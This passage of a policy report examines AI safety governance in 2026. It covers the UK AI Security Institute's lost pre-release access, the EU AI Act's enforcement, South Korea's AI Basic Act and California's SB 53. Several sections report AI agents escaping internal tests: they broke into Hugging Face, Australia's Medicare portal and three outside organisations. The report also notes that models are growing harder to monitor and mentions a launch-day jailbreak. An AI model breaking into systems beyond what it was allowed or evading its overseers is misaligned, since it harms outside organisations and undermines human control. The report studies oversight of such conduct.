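In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to examine some developers' models before release, even though testing was meant to be central to its work (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, and public embarrassment was about the strongest penalty available. The agreements reported by DSIT suggest that access improved over the next two years.

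The trouble in 2026 came from a different direction.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September | The press reports that Anthropic has released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the US Office of the National Cyber Director has asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government has tested them |
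| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the Trump administration has reversed the request |

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model released without prior testing by AISI. Anthropic had offered it only to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the models launched on 22 September. If so, Opus 5.5 would be the second model Anthropic had withheld from AISI within a month.

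A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing new models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". There is some logic in this, because if a model can find weaknesses in widely used software, the first government to test it can repair its own systems before the knowledge spreads. But testing in this order leaves an ally such as Britain exposed for longer, since its hospitals and banks run much of the same software.

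The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) calls the reversal a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Public reports do not establish why the administration changed its mind. Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days before Politico's story, so diplomacy may have contributed to the change.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from Politico's story to the reversal, but AISI was without access for at least 32 days, counting from the first reports about Mythos 5.1. The length matters less than what happened during that time, because AISI can't recover a missed chance to test a model before its release. It could examine Opus 5.5 in October, but Anthropic's customers were already using it by then.

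Under the earlier model of compliance, the two companies had much less to lose by refusing AISI than by refusing the White House. Refusing AISI exposed them to a few days of critical headlines but no fine. Refusing the White House could have damaged their relations with the government that regulates their exports and buys their products. AISI's access turned out to depend on the goodwill of the developers' home government as well as the developers, though it had always appeared to depend only on the developers. A British minister could do little to punish either.

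The episode is less damaging to voluntary testing than it first looks. The US withdrew the request quickly, though no threat of British legislation became public, and later in October the UK government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models. A statute might not have prevented the gap either. A law requiring testing before a model's release in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to Americans. It might have covered the models launched on 22 September, but then two companies would have faced contradictory instructions from two governments.

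### Institutes in five other countries

Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and Australia, which are middle powers like the UK, have also established safety institutes, each as a centre for research and advice.

| Country | Start | Where the institute sits |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government agency |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University |
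| Canada | November 2024 | Federal innovation department, with research run partly through the National Research Council |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, which the state funds |
| Australia | 2026 | Federal industry department |

Other governments that announced separate budgets for their institutes committed much less than AISI receives. Canada committed C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of AISI's annual funding at recent exchange rates. Australia set aside A$29.9 million, less than a quarter of what AISI receives in a year. Singapore's centre received S$50 million in 2022, two years before it became the national institute, and that money also covered work on other technologies.

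Small institutes can still contribute to shared methods. In its first year, Japan's institute published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. In November 2024, an international network of institutes ran its first joint testing exercise on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta had already released. Testers don't need permission to study such a model, which makes it convenient for comparing methods across countries, but their results come too late to influence its release.

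A companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including "least privilege", under which an agent gets only the access it needs for its task, and "interruptibility", which concerns people's ability to stop it. A developer could adopt these principles in its internal tests without saying where they came from, so their influence is harder to trace than that of AISI's work, which sometimes leads a named company to fix a flaw.

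South Korea has gone furthest towards giving its institute a legal basis, through the AI Basic Act. The act leaves enforcement to the science ministry, so the institute is statutory but isn't a regulator. In the other countries, the government can reshape the institute by administrative decision.

The autumn interruption should worry all five. The UK government says AISI's testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body, and it had worked with American developers for almost three years. If Washington could still stop AISI's early access with a request, a smaller institute with less to offer in return has weaker grounds to expect access in a crisis.

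### Ten gaps in the UK framework

Two days after the reported American reversal, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry. At the first hearing, on 13 October, MPs put evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from AISI and government officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). The MPs agreed *Guardrails for growth* four weeks later and published it on 18 November.

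The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The table pairs each gap with an example, most from cases in earlier sections. The committee did not make these pairings.

| Gap | Illustration |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Under the Seoul commitments, each developer chooses its own thresholds |
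| 2. No statutory power to obtain access to models | Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | The Future of Life Institute cannot check what companies report about themselves |
| 4. Weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release | An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal during an internal test |
| 5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release | Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing it |
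| 6. No mandatory reporting of incidents | OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion 30 days after discovering it |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | No UK regulator could delay a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon |
| 8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation whatever its developer later decides |
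| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Equality law hardly ever reaches the developer of a biased model |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | MPs heard safety concerns from people who had already left OpenAI and Anthropic |

The case for statutory access to models and the case for a power to stop their deployment depend on each other. A government that couldn't examine models would have to base an order to halt deployment on rumour or the developer's own tests. If it had access but no power to halt deployment, it might learn how dangerous a model is and be unable to prevent its release. AISI was close to this position with GPT-5, when it knew of a working jailbreak on launch day.

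The committee accepts that AISI's work has been invaluable and that companies have mostly cooperated. But it argues that, even if companies cooperated fully, a government answerable to Parliament and informed by researchers should decide which risks society should accept. Under the present system, company executives decide, and most of them answer to shareholders in another country.

A power to stop deployment would be hard to use until ministers had set a threshold for unacceptable risk. AISI's December results suggest that a model can now break into a well-protected network. Whether that is enough to keep the model off the British market depends on the threshold, which nobody has set, and on how much weight officials give to the developer's safeguards. A regulator told only to prevent "unacceptable" risk would have the same trouble the FSA had with "adequate" resources.

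The power would also only partly protect Britain. A criminal abroad could use a model that was unavailable in the UK to attack a British company, and someone in Manchester could download open weights from a foreign website. The committee acknowledges that firms in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. It therefore recommends several measures together, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention on AI safety. It wants Britain to pursue the convention during its G20 presidency in 2027.

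### Whether an institute should become a regulator

Parliament could give AISI the missing powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator that would set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The officials who best understand the technology could then require developers to fix the flaws they find. Another body might take years to recruit equally good staff.

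The Tony Blair Institute, whose position paper drew on people from industry, universities and civil society, wanted AISI to have a statutory footing and operational independence but no regulatory role. It compared AISI with the National Physical Laboratory, which develops measurement standards and leaves others to enforce them. Its main concern was that developers, who work openly with AISI as a technical body, would stop doing so if the same officials could punish them for what they revealed.

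The concern has some basis in how AISI obtains its best results. A law can compel a company to hand over a model, but it is much less able to make engineers explain the weak points of a safeguard they are still designing or share a prototype they suspect won't work. OpenAI volunteered that kind of help in 2025. If AISI had been a regulator, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have wanted to review every document first, and a prototype might have been out of date by the time AISI saw it.

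Experience in other industries suggests that enforcement powers need not destroy cooperation. American bank examiners worked inside Citibank even though they had legal authority over it, and the factories that Short and Toffel studied kept their promises better under close inspection. A tester that relies on voluntary access can also be hard to trust, because it may avoid confrontation to keep that access, as the SEC's supervisors may have done with Bear Stearns. AISI's August incident report suggests that AISI has not avoided confrontation so far.

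Giving the powers to a separate regulator would not fully solve the problem. If AISI passed its findings to the regulator, developers would soon treat the two bodies as one. If AISI withheld them, the regulator would have to repeat the tests or decide without the results. American nuclear operators accept a compromise in which their industry institute has shared its assessments with the official regulator only in rare cases. A similar arrangement could let AISI warn a regulator about a severe danger while keeping ordinary flaws confidential.

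A legal right to information doesn't have to come with a power to punish, so there are also more options than the debate between ControlAI and the Tony Blair Institute suggests. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can legally require evidence from airlines and manufacturers, but it investigates causes and doesn't assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority handles licensing and regulation. Parliament could likewise entitle AISI to examine any frontier model before its UK release and leave enforcement to another body. Companies could no longer withhold from AISI a model they planned to sell in Britain, but their engineers would have less to fear from speaking openly with it.

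Air accident investigators arrive after a crash, when everyone accepts that something went wrong, whereas AISI would be asking to see a valuable unreleased product that may turn out to be harmless. AISI would have to protect that product from thieves and rival companies, and after its July incident some developers probably doubt that it can. A right of access would also be of little use if AISI received each model two days before launch, so a statute would have to specify how much time and computing power testers get.

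Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. It could help set requirements for private testing firms and develop its open-source testing software, Inspect, which institutes in several countries already use. AISI could continue this work if early access were interrupted again, but the work would not replace tests of unreleased models, which give a government its only chance to learn about a dangerous capability while the developer can still keep it from the public.

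## The European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can legally demand access to models, while Britain's AI Security Institute has to request it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to require documents from developers, examine their models and, in extreme cases, order them to take a model off the European market. By 6 December, the office had sent requests for information but had not opened formal proceedings or fined any developer.

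### Duties on models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for model developers on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal term for large-scale harm that could come from the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of New York's threshold, so the EU duties also cover models some way behind the frontier.

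The count includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, according to *Recital 111* of the Act's explanatory preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Legislators expected to adjust the threshold over time, and they let the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four broadly worded duties. The table pairs each with an example from the Code of Practice, a more detailed document that developers can sign to show how they will comply.

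| Duty in Article 55 | Example from the Code of Practice |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless none can be found or the model is at least as safe as one already assessed |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Define levels of risk in advance, and continue with development or release only if the risk is acceptable |
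| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure |
| Ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | State which attackers the defences should stop, including insiders |

A developer that intentionally or negligently breaks these duties risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* page shows that the same maximum applies to a developer that withholds requested information, gives misleading answers or denies the Commission access to a model. For a large developer, this maximum is high enough to outweigh an expensive delay. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply.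 The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### How the Code of Practice works

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced ones.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still demonstrate compliance with the Act in some other way, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Commission has promised to concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in greater detail.

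Lawyers disagree about how much protection developers get from signing the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this protection as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory complies. Article 55 reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, the official European technical standards that will eventually replace the Code in this role. Until then, developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but this protects them less because the Commission can still decide that their evidence is insufficient.

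This arrangement is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended, with binding principles now and more specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. It also deals with part of the problem that the FSA had with "adequate" financial resources, because an official can check whether a report arrived within five days without first deciding what "undue" means.

The Code is much less specific about release decisions. A signatory promises not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, much as under the Seoul commitments. The main difference is that a signatory must explain its reasoning to the AI Office in a report on each model, and the office can challenge it. How much this constrains developers depends on whether the office has the staff and confidence to do so.

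### Who signed

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* quotes Meta's complaint that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". No Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list.

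The signatures are good evidence that the law changed what companies promised, because the Code would have had little purpose without the law. They are weaker evidence that companies changed their practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks, and signing gave them legal predictability in return for work they were already partly doing. Meta also had a framework, and it remained subject to the Act after refusing to sign.

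### Timetable

The EU introduced the model duties a year before it could enforce them.

| Date | Change for developers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

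The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) also describes the extra time for older models. This extra time is generous because the industry replaces its best models every few months. A developer that released a model in July 2025 may well have retired it before the deadline.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

During the first year, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", private discussions with developers about how they are meeting their duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who has represented such companies, recalls a "very cooperative" approach. The office expects to keep using these talks, but the EU AI Act Newsletter reported before August that it would turn to formal powers where they proved insufficient. The talks resemble the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, though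 the office now also has the formal powers that form the upper levels.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

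The first public test of the powers concerns agents that escaped during internal tests in the summer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly over specific incidents.

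By mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies requests about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

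Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a more cautious Commission spokesperson, who said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) describes the planned investigations as the first formal cases under the Act, so no fine can have preceded them.

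It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during testing. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its release. The Commission could argue that a company which sells advanced models in Europe must manage the dangers of building them. If it loses that argument, the Act will have the same gap as Australia's abandoned guardrails.

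Four months without a fine is little evidence of how strict the EU will be. Christoph compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, under which the Commission opened several cases in the first year but imposed no fines. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, a case opened in December 2026 would lead to a fine in late 2028, after developers had replaced the models involved several times. In October the Commission was still consulting on procedure. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules that would give investigators at least five years, and sometimes ten, to impose a fine.

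Staffing is a more immediate limit. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when enforcement began. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no powers, employs over 100 technical staff. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain wants the EU to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

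### Changes in developers' conduct

The most informative cases follow one company across a date when the law changed or was about to change. Each case also has at least one plausible explanation other than the law.

| Developer | Earlier conduct | Later conduct | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework, and released Grok 4 in July without a safety report | Published both on 20 August 2025 | Public criticism by researchers at rival companies |
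| Google | Published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after release, in April 2025 | Published the Gemini 3 Pro card on release day, in November 2025 | The protest by British MPs and peers |
| Anthropic | Did not give the Commission access to its Mythos model for months | Agreed to access in June 2026 | Political pressure, and OpenAI's offer of access to its own model |

xAI's case is the most persuasive on publication. Its documents appeared 20 days after it announced that it would sign the safety chapter, and it had already let a purely voluntary deadline pass. Even so, Grok 4 was on sale before August 2025, so its compliance deadline was two years away. The Code also requires developers to give their safety reports to the AI Office and asks for public summaries only where these would help to reduce risk. xAI went beyond what the law required at that point, which suggests that something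 else influenced it too.

That confidentiality means scorecards can miss a law's effect. The *AI Safety Index* marked Mistral down partly for lacking a full public framework, but Mistral signed the Code, and outsiders cannot tell whether it gave the AI Office a document that was never made public.

The dispute over Mythos was about access rather than publication. During the dispute, Regnier told IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once its powers began in August. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that Anthropic agreed in June to provide access. The approaching powers probably helped, since a company that expects an order in two months has little to gain by holding out. But before the Commission's powers began, Britain's institute, a trusted technical body, had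 better access than the Commission did. It had been testing Anthropic's models before release without any such law.

The EU and Australia offer a comparison of incident reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident as well as announcing it publicly. Australia had no equivalent duty, and OpenAI took 30 days to tell its government about the Medicare breach. This difference is consistent with the EU duty working, but the incidents were not alike, and OpenAI may have informed Brussels only because it was about to go public. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. Bastians and Herbosch also warn that the Act may not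 require developers to report similar incidents in future.

There is little evidence that the model duties kept products out of Europe. Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models excluded companies based in the EU, and OpenAI's video tool Sora reached the EU about 11 weeks after its American launch. All of this happened before the duties began in August 2025, and Meta's main dispute with European regulators at the time was over data protection. Anthropic's later restriction of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations was probably due more to its talks with the US government than to EU law.

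None of these cases involves a developer cancelling or postponing a release because of the Act's safety duties. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, six months after the duties began. As a signatory to the Code, it is still committed not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable, so the Code may have preserved part of what the company removed from its own policy. But Anthropic makes the initial decision about which risks are unacceptable, and the AI Office had no power to overrule it until August.

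### Criticisms of the EU approach

Business critics say the Act costs too much and holds Europe back. In July 2025, leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying its main duties. For frontier developers, tests and reports cost little compared with training, and companies below the compute threshold normally avoid the heaviest duties. The cost of uncertainty is harder to dismiss, because a developer can't budget for a dispute about whether the law covers its internal research as easily as it can for an outside evaluation.

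Other critics think the EU conceded too much to industry. Campaign groups complained that model providers had better access to the Code's drafters than civil society did, and the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems after heavy lobbying. The Omnibus did not change the duties on model providers, however. Lobbying may have weakened the Code, but Meta still found it too restrictive to sign.

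Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, including Pour Demain, raise a more practical objection. The most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Responsible Care had the same weakness, since its members graded their own progress. The EU has the legal power to check, which the chemical industry's association lacked, but with 36 evaluators it will have to choose its cases carefully.

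Some critics object that the Code mainly codifies what careful developers already did, which is largely true of safety frameworks and adversarial testing. A law can still be useful if it gets companies that lagged behind to adopt these practices, and xAI's documents are modest evidence that the Code does. A law can also make commitments harder to abandon, which matters because several leading developers weakened their voluntary ones in 2025 and 2026. This second benefit will remain unproven until the AI Office enforces the Code against a developer that has lowered its standards.

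### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU threshold, and meet further tests of how advanced and risky they are. Korean officials said at the start that no domestic model qualified. Developers of qualifying models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

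These duties broadly resemble the EU's, but the penalties are much smaller. The maximum Korean fine is roughly $20,000, which a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every 13 seconds. The EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion. If a Korean developer neglects its safety duties, the ministry must also first order it to correct the fault, and can fine it only for ignoring the order.

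The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so companies did not risk even the small penalty during 2026. It is too early to judge enforcement, and there is little sign so far that the act has changed how frontier developers test or release models. Its more immediate requirements cover other matters, such as labelling AI-generated content and making large foreign providers appoint a local representative, whom officials could at least contact after an incident.

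The Korean act suggests that a binding statute is not necessarily stronger than a voluntary arrangement. Britain's institute, working under a voluntary arrangement, has found flaws that developers then fixed, while South Korea can't yet point to a comparable result from its legal duties.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

If developers' security improves markedly between July and December 2026, simply comparing the two months will not show how much of the improvement came from the EU's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident only a few weeks earlier, and a developer that had just watched a competitor's agents attack another company would have tightened its test environments whatever the law required. Models also became better at hacking over the same months, which made stronger containment more urgent.

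California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks before South Korea's, and most of the developers they cover had been subject to EU duties since August 2025. If a company introduced one worldwide procedure in early 2026, the timing alone would not show which of the three laws prompted it.

A comparison group helps, but only for some questions. Suppose that companies that signed the Code gave outside testers an average of 10 days with each model in 2024 and 16 days in 2026, while companies that didn't sign went from 8 days to 12. These figures are invented. The estimated effect of signing would be

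(16 − 10) − (12 − 8) = 2 days.

Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as a frightening incident. It also removes the effect of the Act, because Meta has to obey the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. Because companies chose whether to sign, the remaining two days could reflect differences that existed before the Code, as with the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care.

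Analysts can also misjudge the law's effects because companies may act before it applies. Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to give the Commission access to Mythos. This is one of the law's likelier effects, but an analyst who counted everything before August as "before the law" would put it in the wrong period. Starting the "after" period when Parliament passed the Act would avoid that mistake, but would leave more than two years in which other things could have changed.

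More specific evidence is easier to interpret. A document that appears days after a deadline, in the format the regulator asked for, is hard to attribute to general concern about safety. The same is true when a company reports similar incidents promptly where the law requires it and slowly elsewhere. The AI Office will hold the best evidence of this kind because it receives reports on each new model, including details developers don't publish. It could disclose, without naming companies, how often its questions led a developer to repeat a test, strengthen a safeguard or postpone a release.

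## California's frontier AI law and the Hugging Face incident

California officials, like the European Commission, questioned OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had been in force for more than six months. State officials said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold, but in November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI under much older laws that don't mention AI.

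### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener announced he was expanding SB 53 to follow the group's "trust, but verify" approach. Newsom signed it that September. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

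The new law required much less of developers. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, the ability to shut a model down completely, and fines based on the cost of computing. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 itself after the technology industry lobbied them.

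### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets the same thresholds as New York's act: 10²⁶ computing operations for frontier developers, and $500 million in annual revenue for large developers, which have the heaviest duties. The computing total includes later fine-tuning, and the law covers anyone who has begun to train a model on that scale.

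| Duty | Who has it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time of release |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
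| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Allow certain employees to report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | At all times |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. Another is the risk from models the developer uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Each developer still decides what counts as too dangerous, as it did under the Seoul commitments, because legislators did not set the thresholds.

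SB 53's requirement to publish a report at release closes the gap that Google used when it called the public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless the access is mainly to help develop or evaluate the model. It would be hard to describe a product open to the general public that way. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to use outside evaluators.

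Incident reports and the summaries on internal use go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and are confidential. Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

The whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to the developer punishing them, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous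 internal channel and share the reports it receives with their directors every quarter.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed which employees its whistleblower protections cover. The criticism is fair, because an engineer who trains models may notice a danger before the safety staff do. But "illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53.

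The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A developer can incur a penalty by failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about its management of catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. In the earlier model of compliance, a fine of that size was far too small by itself to outweigh an expensive delay.

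### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, explains the thinking behind this design. Legislators face what the report calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce the missing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so they are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

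The law's most original feature is that it gives legal force to companies' own promises. Suppose a developer's framework says that outside experts will test every new model for hacking ability before release. If the developer releases a model without those tests, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The state can enforce the promise without having to decide that outside testing is necessary or describe how to do it, and a promise this specific is easy to check.

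Enforcement depends on what a company has promised, and phrases like "may consider" give the attorney general nothing to enforce. A company can also rewrite an inconvenient promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. The law could require Anthropic to explain such a change, but not to keep the old commitment.

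Companies may also make weaker promises if those promises are enforceable, since their lawyers have good reason to advise against any sentence that could cost $1 million. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary document may not count as violating the compliance framework. The law's ban on false statements reduces this problem because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any setting, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

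The "verify" half is weaker. SB 53 requires no audit and, unlike the EU's AI Act, gives no official the right to test a model. Cal OES mostly receives summaries written by the companies. The main checks are employees willing to speak up and an attorney general willing to sue. Singer and colleagues recognise this weakness and say California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. Members of the report's writing and advisory groups now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

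New York and Illinois adopted the same basic design as California. The American Enterprise Institute identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common elements of the three laws. Illinois also requires annual audits from 2028, which add some of the verification that California's law lacks. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but a shorter deadline makes no difference when an incident falls outside the definition of a reportable incident.

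### The first months in force

SB 53 could do little to change which companies published safety frameworks, because twelve already had one by December 2025, including all the leading American developers. The Legislature described frameworks as established industry practice in its findings, but objected that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

Mistral and Z.ai, which had failed to publish the full frameworks they promised at Seoul, probably earned too little in 2025 to count as large developers. The law was therefore least likely to bind some of the companies with the most to change. It mattered more for xAI, which had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. From January 2026, a large developer that did the same would break the law.

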